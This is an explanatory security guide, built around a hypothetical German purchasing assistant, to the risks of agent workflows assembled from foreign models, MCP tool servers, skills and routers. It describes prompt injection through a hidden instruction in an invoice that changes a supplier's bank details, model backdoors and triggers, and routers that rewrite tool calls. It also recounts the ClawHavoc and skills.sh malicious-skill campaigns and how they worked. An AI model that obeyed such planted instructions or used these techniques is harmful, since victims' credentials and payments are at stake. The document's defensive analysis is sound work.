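# Securing AI agent workflows built from models, tools and plugins from several countries

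## What an agent workflow is made of and who controls each part

An AI agent workflow is a task that a language model carries out in several steps, choosing and calling other software as needed. On its own, a language model takes in and produces text. With tools, it can search a mailbox, look up a supplier in a database and write to that supplier about a mistake in an invoice. A person may step in only at the end, or not at all. *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, an article from the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees several agent standards, contrasts this with the older pattern, in which the model suggests a list of steps and the user performs them one by one.

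An organisation seldom builds every part of an agent workflow itself. The *model* may come from one company and the *harness* from another. The harness is the program that runs the model. It gives the model its input, reads the output and carries out the actions the output calls for. A *tool server* is a program that offers the harness particular actions, such as searching a mailbox or altering a record. A *skill* is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do one kind of task. A *plugin* bundles skills, tool servers and settings so that users can install them together, and a *marketplace* is a public site or registry where users find all of these. Any part that someone else supplies is a *component*.

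*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes much the same structure, with external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows around a language model. The agencies warn that every component gives an attacker another way in. The risk from each component depends on who supplies it, what it can reach, and who can alter it later.

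A hypothetical German manufacturer uses an AI purchasing assistant. The assistant reads emailed invoices, compares them with orders, updates supplier records and asks suppliers for quotations. It has no access to the company's bank, but the accounts department pays each invoice into whatever account the supplier database shows. The assistant's model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters and run them. A laboratory in China developed the model, and a hosting company runs it in Singapore. The harness comes from a US software company. A US vendor provides the tool server for email, and a volunteer in Brazil maintains the one for the supplier database. The manufacturer found the assistant's invoice-reading skill on a public marketplace. One large supplier, in Japan, uses its own agent to answer requests for quotations.

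### How the assistant handles one request

Suppose a buyer asks the assistant whether this morning's invoice for ball bearings matches the order. Before any request comes in, the harness has already asked each tool server what it offers. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the standard that most tool servers follow, each tool on the list has a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a formal statement of the parameters that the tool accepts. The work then goes round in a loop:

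1. The harness puts together a single body of text, the model's *context*. It contains the harness's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the names and descriptions of the skills on the machine, and the buyer's request. The harness sends all of this to Singapore.
2. The model returns a proposed call: the name of the mail-search tool, with the supplier's name and today's date as parameters.
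3. The harness checks the form of the call and, depending on its settings, asks the buyer to approve it. It then passes the call to the email tool server in the United States.
4. The tool server searches the mailbox and returns the message with its attachment.
5. The harness adds this result to the context and sends the longer context back to the model.

In later rounds, the model may issue calls to load the invoice skill, run a script that extracts the text of the PDF, and look up the order in the supplier database. The loop stops when the model returns an answer with no further calls.

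The model proposes actions, but only the harness and tool servers can carry them out in the mailbox or the database, so any firm limit on what the assistant can do has to be built into one of those programs. The specification says there "should" be a person who can refuse a tool call, which in a technical standard is a recommendation, and the protocol doesn't prescribe how users interact with tools. The US company that wrote the harness and the people who configured it decide whether the buyer ever sees a request for approval.

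Everything a tool returns also becomes input to the model, including error messages, which the specification recommends passing on so that the model can correct its call and try again. The author of a tool server can therefore add text to the model's input through the tool's description, its results and its error messages.

The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) follows the same path through a travel assistant. A short prompt triggers lookups of the user's location, the nearest international airport, visa requirements and flights, and each result travels back up the chain. The agency points out that unconnected tool servers can still receive each other's information, because the client, the part of the harness that talks to tool servers, may share it freely. In the purchasing assistant, only the context links the US email vendor with the Brazilian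 database software. If the model copies a bank account number from a supplier record into an email, the email vendor receives that number.

### The standards that join the parts

Without a common standard, each assistant needs its own connector for each tool, so ten assistants and twenty tools would require up to two hundred connectors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, replaces these with one format for listing tools, calling them and returning results. A tool server written once then works with any harness that follows the standard. *Protocols in Production*, an AI Central newsletter article, reports more than 10,000 published servers by early 2026.

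Until July 2026, a harness calling a remote tool server first opened a session, which the server tracked across calls. The revision that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project prepared for that month makes each request self-contained. If a server has to remember something, such as a half-finished order, it can return an identifier, which the model repeats in its next call. More of the workflow's memory therefore passes through the context, where the model can use it and an administrator who logs the context can inspect it.

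Anthropic contributed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, so it no longer owns the standard alone. The foundation launched in December 2025, and OpenAI, a co-founder, describes it as a directed fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation. Its membership is international, with Huawei, Lenovo and Hitachi named among the new members in February 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). In October the foundation reported 305 member organisations, with China's Ant Group among the latest to join (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). On 22 October it also announced the skill format, Agent Skills, as one of its projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

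The foundation maintains the rules for messages and files, but it does not oversee the components themselves. MCP does not require tool servers to be reviewed, and anyone can write and publish one, which is how a manufacturer in Germany comes to rely on a server written by a volunteer in Brazil.

MCP connects an agent to its tools. To communicate with other agents, the purchasing assistant uses Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in April 2025 and that joined the same foundation in August 2026, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). An agent that follows A2A publishes an *agent card*, a structured file that lists what the agent can do and how to contact it. The German assistant reads the Japanese agent's card, creates a task (such as a quotation for 400 bearings), and receives status updates and eventually a price.

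The difference matters for control because a tool on an MCP server has a declared name and set of parameters, while the agent described by an agent card is a second workflow with its own model, harness and tools. A2A keeps each agent's internal state, memory and tool configuration private, as AI Central explains. Suppliers have good reason to want that privacy, but it means the manufacturer cannot tell from the exchange which model, in which country, has read its request.

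### Why a plain text file can be an attack

By the third or fourth round of the invoice check, the context holds text from at least six parties: the US harness company, the email vendor, the Brazilian volunteer, the skill's publisher, the buyer, and whoever sent the invoice. The model receives all of it as one sequence. A harness can mark where each piece begins and ends, and developers can train a model to give some pieces priority over others, but the markings help only as far as the model has learned to follow them. Nothing inside the model guarantees that it won't treat a sentence in an email as a command.

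*Prompt injection* exploits this. An attacker places text in material that the model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. When the agent then takes actions that its user did not ask for, the result is *agent hijacking*. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledge that language models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from those an attacker has embedded in a web page, an email or a calendar event. Their post on tool annotations (the labels by which a tool server describes its tools as, for example, read-only) cites a demonstration that needed only a malicious description in a Google Calendar event, a calendar tool server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine.

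Databases once had a similar problem. Early websites often built a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, so a visitor could type something that the database would run as a command. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text through separate channels, so that the database never interprets the text as part of the command. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, use this comparison to show that skills lack such a separation. Instructions and data both reach the model as natural language, through the same channel, and the harness has no basis for refusing to treat one as the other.

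MCP's schemas restore a little of the separation, since the model has to express each call in a fixed form. But a schema doesn't constrain the reason for a call. It can ensure that the bank account field contains a valid account number, but not that the account belongs to the supplier.

So an attack on the purchasing assistant could arrive as an ordinary invoice. Suppose the PDF contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to replace the supplier's bank details with those of a different account. A scanner that looks for malicious code would find none. The skill's script extracts the instruction with the rest of the text, and the harness adds it to the context. If the model follows it, the next call it proposes is a valid update to the supplier database. The accounts department then pays the attacker, even though no program has malfunctioned in the usual sense.

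The word "reliably" in the MCP maintainers' admission matters because models differ. Li and colleagues note that reported behaviour varies between models under identical attacks from skills. *Careful adoption*, a paper by government agencies, recommends filters that look for injected instructions, but claims only that input controls can partially mitigate the risk. Partial protection has some value against a single careless attempt, but much less against an attacker who can send a new invoice every day until one works.

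### A skill compared with an ordinary software package

A skill is a folder of files. Only one file, SKILL.md, is required. It has a short header that states the skill's name and purpose, followed by instructions in prose. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and further instruction files. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and Li and colleagues report that several dozen agent products have since adopted it.

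An agent loads a skill in stages to save space in the context. At startup, the harness adds only each skill's name and description to the model's standing instructions. When the model judges that a request fits a description, the agent reads the full SKILL.md into the context. That file may direct the agent to read other files or run a script. The model receives the script's output but never its source code. If the invoice script copied every PDF to an outside address and then returned the correct totals, the model would receive only the totals.

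Skills share many of the risks of ordinary software packages, the bundles of reusable code that programmers download from public registries. Strangers write them, and users install them by name, often without reading them. Authors can publish new versions, and the code may fetch more code from elsewhere. An attacker can register a name that resembles a popular one or take over an honest author's account. Malicious skills have already reached users in these ways.

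The model carries out a skill's written instructions, whereas an ordinary package's documentation can cause harm only if a person reads it and follows bad advice. A reviewer can read a skill's instructions, but the same paragraph may lead to different actions depending on the user's request, the other tools in the session and the model. Li and colleagues note that reading a skill's contents does not reveal all the behaviour they will produce across every possible request.

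Filtering out instructions also works less well on skills written in prose. A filter might reasonably treat a command in an invoice as suspicious, since invoices do not normally contain commands. But a skill consists entirely of instructions, and a malicious instruction looks like the others.

The model selects when to run a skill based on a description that the skill's author wrote, whereas a programmer decides where to call an ordinary package. The publisher of an invoice skill could describe it as suitable for any task that involves payments, so that the model loads it far more often than the manufacturer intended.

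What a skill can do also depends on the harness. A skill's header can list the tools it may use, but the standard does not require a harness to enforce the list. Li and colleagues found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, applies the list when it authorises tool calls, but the company's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, does not read it. A skill that the manufacturer found safe when testing it under one harness could therefore be able to use more tools under another.

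Li and colleagues conclude that skills are a step backwards in security from ChatGPT Plugins, a product that OpenAI closed in 2024 and that shares little but its name with today's plugins. This is hard to dispute, because ChatGPT Plugins restricted each plugin to a declared list of operations, ran its code on the provider's servers, and required a review before publication. The skill standard requires none of this. The gap between skills and ordinary packages looks smaller, because package code also tends to run with the permissions of whoever installed it, and its author usually does not have to declare what it will access. A company that already has rules for packages can apply most of them to a skill's scripts, but it will need other controls for the skill's instructions.

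### The inventory

The manufacturer cannot protect components that it does not know it has. Among the practices that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend are a trusted registry of third-party components and a list of approved tools and versions. Both depend on a plain inventory, which for the purchasing assistant looks like this:

| Component | Maker | Place of hosting | Who can change it | What it can read | What it can do |
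| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight model | Laboratory in China | Hosting company's servers in Singapore | The hosting company, by loading another version or altering settings; the laboratory only through new releases | Everything the harness sends: requests, emails, invoices, supplier records | Propose tool calls, though it carries out none itself |
| Harness | Software company in the US | Manufacturer's server in Germany | The software company, through updates; the manufacturer, through settings | The whole context, files on the server, access tokens (credentials for other services) | Run every tool call and script |
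| Email tool server | Vendor in the US | Vendor's cloud in the US | The vendor, at any time | The purchasing mailbox and the contents of each call | Search mail, and send it in the purchasing department's name |
| Supplier-database tool server | Volunteer in Brazil | Manufacturer's server in Germany | The volunteer, or anyone who takes over the volunteer's account, through updates | Supplier records, including bank details | Add and alter records; as a local program, anything its user account permits |
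| Invoice-reading skill | Unknown publisher on a public marketplace | Copy on the manufacturer's server in Germany | The publisher or the marketplace operator, through updates | Invoices; through its scripts, any file that the harness's user account can open | Give the model instructions; run scripts |
| Supplier's agent | Supplier in Japan | Japan, as far as the manufacturer knows | The supplier, and whoever supplies the supplier | The tasks and messages that the assistant sends | Quote prices, accept orders, return text to the model's context |

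The column on who can change a component is the one most likely to be missing from an existing software list. The hosting company could replace the copy in Singapore overnight, but the Chinese laboratory, which might attract the most attention in a security review, cannot alter it. The US email vendor can change its service without changing any file in Germany. According to the NSA, a tool server that users have already approved can often gain new capabilities or access to new data without fresh approval, and users often do not learn of the change.

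"Unknown publisher" should stay in the table. It means that nobody can vouch for a component whose scripts can open any file the harness can access, and the manufacturer may decide for that reason alone to write its own invoice skill.

Some dangers come from combinations of parts, so reading the table row by row can miss them. The programmer Simon Willison names three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Here, the supplier database holds private data, the mailbox brings in untrusted content, and the email tool sends messages out. If a workflow has only two of these capabilities, adding an apparently harmless tool can supply the third. The MCP maintainers conclude more generally that risk depends on the whole session, since users routinely combine tools from several servers.

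The government agencies describe a hypothetical case close to the German one, in which a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, and uses it to modify contracts and approve payments. This is a form of the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone who lacks authority acts through a trusted program that has it. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. An inventory that graded each tool by its own importance would have put the compromised tool near the bottom.

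The six rows leave out the software libraries that the harness and both tool servers depend on, which come from still other authors. For these libraries, the agencies refer buyers to US guidance on software bills of materials, which are itemised lists of the parts inside a program.

### What it means for a component to cross a border

The table contains six countries, counting Germany, but a word like "foreign" can refer to at least three facts about a component: where its maker works, where it processes data, and which country's law applies. The country is often not the same for all three.

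The supplier-database tool server's only link to Brazil is that its volunteer maintainer lives there. The code runs in Germany and, if it works as intended, sends no supplier records to Brazil. The records that the assistant looks up go to Singapore, because the harness adds them to the model's context. The maintainer's location still matters, since the maintainer decides what goes into the next update. It matters less for assessing the risk of attack, because someone who steals the maintainer's password can be anywhere.

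A laboratory in China trained the model, but a hosting company runs it on a server in Singapore. The manufacturer's emails and invoices go to that server, and the laboratory receives none of them unless the hosting company passes them on. A manager who rejects the model only to keep company data out of China has therefore misunderstood where the data go. However, hosting the model in Singapore doesn't rule out the possibility that the laboratory's training put something unwanted into it, and neither would running it on the manufacturer's own computers.

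Which laws apply to an email depends on the companies and people involved as well as on where the machines are. The German manufacturer remains responsible under European and German law for personal data in its emails, wherever it sends them. The hosting company must obey Singapore's law and, if its parent company is based elsewhere, possibly that country's law too. Several countries' laws can therefore apply to the same email, and moving the server to Frankfurt would remove only some of them.

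For the supplier's agent, all three answers appear to be Japan. The manufacturer has to rely on the supplier for this, because the agent may forward the request to a model in another country and A2A does not require it to disclose that. If the answers matter, the manufacturer will have to get them written into the supply contract.

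## Choosing and hosting a model from another country

The purchasing assistant's model came from a laboratory in China, and a manager who objects to that could have any of four worries. A malicious email might hijack this model more easily than another. The laboratory, or someone who tampered with its training data, might have taught the model to misbehave when it receives a secret signal. The downloaded files might be counterfeit, or might run harmful code as they load. Or a company between the harness and the model might read and change the traffic. The laboratory's nationality matters mainly for the first two worries. Each worry needs its own check, because a model that passes one check can still fail another.

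### How easily attackers can hijack the model

Models differ in how often they follow instructions planted in an email or document. The difference comes partly from training and partly from filters that a developer runs around the model on its own service. Testers measure this by running the model as an agent on invented emails and files with attacks planted in them, then counting how often the agent does what the attacker wanted.

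The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has run such tests on several Chinese models. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four US models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login credentials.

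That figure may not support a general rule about Chinese models. The US Commerce Secretary presented the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", and CAISI was acting on a presidential plan that directs it to evaluate Chinese models. This political context helps explain why the announcement reads like the result of a contest between countries, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong. The ratio also omits the underlying rates. Twelve times could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%. CAISI ran downloaded weights, so the figure does not describe DeepSeek's own online service.

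CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more useful to a buyer in the manufacturer's position. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a Beijing company, with HijackEval, a private test that puts the agent in a simulated workspace with email, a calendar and documents. It first tried 31 publicly known attacks, which covered four attacker goals and arrived through an email, a calendar event or a document. For each model, CAISI picked the best attack on one set of scenarios and scored it on another. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

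CAISI then used an automated system that keeps writing new attacks against one model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models. The test covered only one attacker goal and one entry point. Its result probably still deserves more weight than the clean score on public attacks, because developers can train a model against known attacks. In earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI found that attacks written for that model succeeded far more often than ready-made ones.

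CAISI discloses a weakness in its comparison between countries. It ran the US models with their developers' system-level safeguards switched on, including filters for particular subjects, and ran the Chinese models without any, because a company hosting the weights itself would get no such safeguards. For the German manufacturer, that is a fair comparison of what it would be using. But it doesn't show whether Chinese laboratories train models that are easier to hijack, since both the training and the safeguards differ.

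US models can be hijacked too. In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one success against every model. The models differed sharply in how many attacks worked, and the more capable ones were not consistently more resistant. CAISI later found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was better than GLM-5.2 at developing software exploits, but this isn't evidence that it is better at resisting a malicious invoice.

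Neither the DeepSeek nor the GLM-5.2 hijacking comparison included a European model, so a German company that preferred one for its origin would have to run its own tests. The two evaluations are just over nine months apart, and their results on Chinese models look quite different. The exact version of the model and the filters around it are a better guide to hijacking risk than the country it comes from.

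### Hidden triggers in the weights

If an attacker adds training examples in which a particular phrase leads to a harmful action, the model can learn to take that action when it sees the phrase and behave normally the rest of the time. Researchers call this a *backdoor*. In the purchasing assistant, the trigger might be an odd code in an invoice's reference field, and the model might respond by proposing the attacker's bank account for payment. This would be harder to catch than prompt injection, because the invoice would contain no instruction for a filter or a person to notice.

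The laboratory could plant a trigger deliberately, but so could an outsider whose text ends up in the training data, or someone who trains the laboratory's model a little further and uploads the result. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns in particular about this last route, in which users adapt agent models and share them on sites such as Hugging Face, the largest public library of models.

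*Malice in Agentland* (2025), a paper on backdoors in the AI supply chain, cites a study by Souly, Rando and colleagues, who found that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned samples regardless of the size of the training set. A larger training set therefore protects against poisoned data less than one might expect.

This evidence comes from experiments in which researchers poison a model themselves and then check whether the trigger works. The experiments show that the attack is feasible, but not that any laboratory or government has put a trigger into a model it released. CAISI's hijacking results aren't evidence of a trigger either, since a model can also follow planted instructions because its developer trained it poorly to resist them.

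A buyer can run thousands of realistic invoices through the model and look for unexplained actions, or compare its answers with those of a model from an unrelated developer. But a clean result means only that no test invoice contained the trigger, and nobody can try every possible phrase. CAISI's tests would miss a trigger for the same reason. Changing the host would not remove a trigger either. The manufacturer can, however, limit the damage from a bad proposal, whichever model makes it.

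### Whether the files are genuine and safe to load

An open-weight model is a set of files, mostly numbers by size, that can also include settings and program code. Files in some older weight formats, based on Python's pickle format, can run code when a program opens them. The newer safetensors format holds only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, but the same folder may still contain a script that the author asks the user to run.

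Attackers have used this route. *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (2024) cites a study that found nine malicious scripts for loading datasets on Hugging Face. This finding gives little indication of how common such attacks are. Lookalike names are also a risk, as with software packages, because a hurried administrator could download a model from the wrong account.

The checks here are more conclusive than those for triggers. The manufacturer, or its host, can download from the laboratory's official account, prefer safetensors files, refuse any bundled code, and open the files first on an isolated machine. It can also compare each file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, with the one the laboratory published. A matching hash shows that the copy is the one the laboratory released, but it can't rule out a hidden trigger that was already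 in the model at release.

A model may also exist in several versions. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because the developer, Z.ai, appeared to serve that version to users. CAISI then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to rule out mistakes in its own installation. A hosting company's customer can run the same check, which should expose a wrong or badly damaged model but probably not a subtle alteration.

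### Resellers between the agent and the model

An encrypted connection keeps outsiders from reading a message in transit, but the encryption ends at the server the harness connects to. That server does not always belong to the company running the model. A *router*, also called a relay or gateway, resells access to many companies' models through a single account. Customers use routers for convenience, for lower prices, or because a developer doesn't sell in their country.

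*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the router can read and alter the traffic passing through it. The router decrypts each request, then opens a second encrypted connection to the model's host. In between, it holds everything as readable text, including any passwords in the context, and can copy any of it without leaving a trace. It can also rewrite a tool call on the way back, for example by replacing the bank account the model proposed with a different one. The altered call is valid in form, and the harness has no original to compare it with.

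In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers, bought on marketplaces such as Taobao, and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid and eight free routers inserted malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen routers used Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet. Two of the nine that inserted code hid this behaviour in ways that a short trial would have missed. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a developer's detailed account of the study, reports that one waited for 50 requests before acting and the other acted only in Rust or Go projects where the agent ran commands without asking for approval.

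The customer may not know how many routers handle its requests, because one reseller can buy from another and the harness is configured only with the address of the first. When Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected routers, other people's traffic flowed through them, exposing 99 credentials across 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without approval.

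A later study is somewhat more reassuring. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 routers offering GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no malicious insertion in 3,332 responses. Four routers returned tool calls that the request had expressly forbidden, but none did so when the researchers repeated the test. The sample hardly overlaps with that of Liu and colleagues, who drew mostly on Chinese-language marketplaces and ran a working agent. Wu and colleagues chose services with English interfaces that accepted cards or PayPal, and sent single harmless requests, which would not set off a trigger that waits for an agent running unsupervised. Neither sample was random, so neither can be used to estimate how common malicious behaviour is among routers in general.

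Substitution seems to be more common than sabotage. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited three unofficial resellers and found that 11 of 24 advertised models failed a test that identifies models by their characteristic answers. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, also found silent substitutions among ten commercial gateways, along with lost conversation history and billing errors. A manufacturer that chose a model for its resistance to hijacking could therefore be using a different one.

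Coding agents have little built-in protection against altered responses. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) altered model responses before they reached four agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They used four methods, from crudely replacing the response to rewriting the model's explanation so that it matched the malicious action. Without added protection, every method worked on every agent. Lists of permitted commands and a second model that reviewed responses gave only partial protection. So did a filter that Liu and colleagues tested, which blocked unlisted download sites and packages. Crosley reports that the filter stopped every ordinary attack in a synthetic test but none from an attacker who knew how it worked.

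The model's provider could close part of this gap by signing each tool call, so the harness could detect any change. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that does this. Xie and colleagues propose a fix that doesn't need the provider's help. Their router handles messages inside a hardware enclave, a sealed part of the processor that the router's operator cannot read. Before sending anything, the harness checks a signed statement of exactly which program is running there. The design blocked all the attacks they tried and added about six milliseconds per request. But it assumes that the model and its provider are honest, and it protects only customers whose router operator adopts it.

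A company can also run a router itself to avoid relying on an unknown operator, but it still depends on the router's software. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, the most widely used open-source router. These versions collected credentials from the machines that installed them.

### Comparing the hosting options

The realistic choices for the manufacturer's open-weight model compare as follows. They include a reseller because a cheap "host" may turn out to be one.

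| Option | Who can read the traffic | Who can change the model or its answers | Updates | Risk of losing access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer's own computers | The manufacturer's administrators | The manufacturer's staff, or an intruder | The manufacturer has to find, test and install them, and supply its own filters | Low: the downloaded copy keeps working |
| Hosting company in Germany | The hosting company as well | The hosting company, by changing the version or settings | As the contract provides | Moderate: another host can run the same weights |
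| Developer's own service in China | The developer, subject to Chinese law | The developer, at any time | Automatic, perhaps with the developer's filters, but a tested version may disappear | Moderate: the manufacturer can move to a copy of the weights |
| Reseller | The reseller, any resellers behind it, and the final host | Any of them, including individual tool calls | Usually unknown | High: four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified have closed |

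A closed model, such as the strongest US ones, is available only from its developer or the developer's partners, so a buyer who lost access would have to change models. Some buyers have already lost access because of their country. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI's service is not directly accessible from China, Russia or Iran, and that Anthropic does not allow sales in regions it doesn't support. A buyer's own government could also cut off access by banning models from particular countries.

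Self-hosting is the best option for data and continuity, but it makes the manufacturer responsible for everything else. A company without staff to maintain a model server may well be safer using a competent host than running a neglected server of its own.

### The choice for the purchasing assistant

The manufacturer should first ask its Singapore host whether it runs the weights on its own machines or forwards requests to another company. If it forwards them, it is a reseller, and the invoices may be passing through companies that are not in the inventory. If it runs the weights itself, it is technically equivalent to a German host. Moving to a German host would simplify the legal questions and keep supplier records in the country, but would not protect against hijacking or hidden triggers.

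If the model has open weights, the manufacturer can keep its own verified copy, which it can't do with a closed model. It can then send the same test questions to that copy and to the host from time to time and compare the answers. Wu and colleagues tested how well this kind of check detects substitution by mixing answers from GPT-6 Astra with answers from a cheaper related model, GPT-6 Luna. The check caught every complete replacement and about 78% of cases in which half the answers came from Luna, but only 4% of cases in which a quarter did. It would probably reveal an honest mistake by the host but might miss a host that deliberately substituted another model only occasionally.

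For this workflow, the manufacturer could reasonably keep the open-weight model if it does well on hijacking tests that use the manufacturer's own kinds of invoices, and run it with a German host under a contract that names the exact version and forbids forwarding. If it does badly, a closed US model with its developer's filters may resist hijacking better, as CAISI's GLM-5.2 results suggest. The manufacturer would then send its supplier records to a US company and rely on that company to keep selling to it. With either model, an invoice from a stranger can still lead the assistant to propose a change of bank details, so neither model justifies letting the assistant make that change on its own.

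## How malicious skills and plugins have reached users

The manufacturer took its invoice-reading skill from a public marketplace and does not know who wrote it. In 2026, researchers found hundreds of malicious skills on such marketplaces. Attackers published skills that looked useful, and users or agents installed them and followed the instructions, so the attackers rarely needed to exploit a flaw in a model or harness.

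### The ClawHavoc campaign

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars and chat accounts. Users can get skills for it from ClawHub, a marketplace where anyone can publish. At the start of February, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious. It attributed 335 of those to what appeared to be one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw agent did part of the audit, and Koi researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding.

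The attackers chose popular subjects. More than 100 of the skills were cryptocurrency tools, 57 were for handling YouTube videos, and 17 were for connecting the assistant to Gmail, Google Drive and similar services. The documentation looked professional, but under the heading "Prerequisites" the attackers claimed that the skill needed an extra program called openclaw-agent. They told Windows users to download a compressed file from GitHub, open it with a password printed in the listing, and run the program inside, which recorded keystrokes and stole credentials. The password kept antivirus software from scanning the file's contents. They told Mac users to copy a command from a text-sharing site and paste it into Terminal, the Mac's command window.

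Koi traced what happened next on a Mac:

1. The pasted command displayed a plausible installer address, while a disguised part of it contacted the attackers' server.
2. The server returned a short script.
3. The script downloaded a program, cleared the label that macOS attaches to downloaded files so that it can check them, and started the program.
4. The program matched Atomic Stealer, a known family of malware that collects saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, documents and the keys that developers use to log in to servers.

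The attackers' upload to ClawHub was a page of text with a link in it, so the skill did not have to contain the Atomic Stealer malware. The attackers did not have to write the malware either, because criminals can rent it on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month.

The six skills outside the campaign used other methods. Two did search Polymarket, a betting site, but one line buried in several hundred lines of working code gave the attacker remote control of the computer whenever the user ran a search. Another posed as a weather tool and sent OpenClaw's configuration file, which held credentials, to an outside address. A user who refused to install unfamiliar prerequisites would have avoided the main campaign but not these six skills.

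Anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish on ClawHub, according to The Hacker News. A banned publisher could return a week later with a new account, or immediately with one opened in advance. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, then added a button for reporting skills, and ClawHub began to hide any skill that more than three users had reported. This can shorten an attack that somebody has already noticed, but four accounts could presumably also hide an honest competitor's skill. Nobody was likely to read every submission by hand, because new skills rose from under 50 a day in mid-January to over 500 a day by early February, according to the security company Snyk.

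### Why the ClawHavoc totals differ

Published totals for malicious skills on ClawHub run from 341 to 1,184. Most of the difference comes from what each company counted, and when.

Koi's first audit found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then listed. By 16 February, the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count of malicious ones had reached 824. The new finds included fake security scanners and PDF tools, the category that includes the manufacturer's invoice skill.

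The Chinese security company Antiy counted malicious packages across ClawHub's upload history, including those ClawHub had since taken down. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, which draws on Antiy's work, gives a total of 1,184 by 5 February. Because that total includes removed packages, dividing it by the number of skills on the site on any one day would give a meaningless percentage. SlowMist, a blockchain security company, counted 472. This is also only a total, so it can't be turned into a rate either, and it probably overlaps heavily with the other two counts.

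Antiy's most useful finding may be that 12 accounts published the 1,184 packages, and that one account published 677 of them. A limit on how many skills a new account can publish would have made the campaign smaller even if nobody had recognised any of the files as malicious. None of these totals is a count of victims.

### Harmless copies that later turned harmful

A second large campaign ran through July 2026 on skills.sh, a marketplace operated by the US company Vercel. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, it began on 2 July, when someone using the GitHub name karli-paperclip copied the entire source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it under an organisation name close to the real one. The attacker's copies of Paperclip's skills appeared on skills.sh on 5 July and were identical to the genuine ones at that point.

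On 11 July the attacker added the same installation guide to seven folders. An agent that followed the guide would download a program from the attacker's server, run it and delete it. The program searched more than 100 places for passwords, cloud credentials and login keys and sent back whatever it found. The marketplace listings stayed the same, so the harmful version kept the installs and reputation of the harmless one.

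The attacker also put the dangerous command in the guide, so a reviewer could have read a skill's whole main file, SKILL.md, and found nothing wrong. Each main file described an ordinary task and directed the agent to the guide only if Paperclip was not yet installed. Some skills linked to the guide only through another skill. In the guide, the attacker called the malicious copy the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned agents against the genuine package.

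The same attacker also published two packages containing similar malware on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Other researchers caught the first in under two hours and the second within one hour. The skills stayed up for three weeks after they became harmful, until Zenity Labs came across them on 1 August while preparing a conference talk. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of hearing about them. This is only one attacker, but the comparison suggests that far fewer people were looking for malware in skills than in Python packages.

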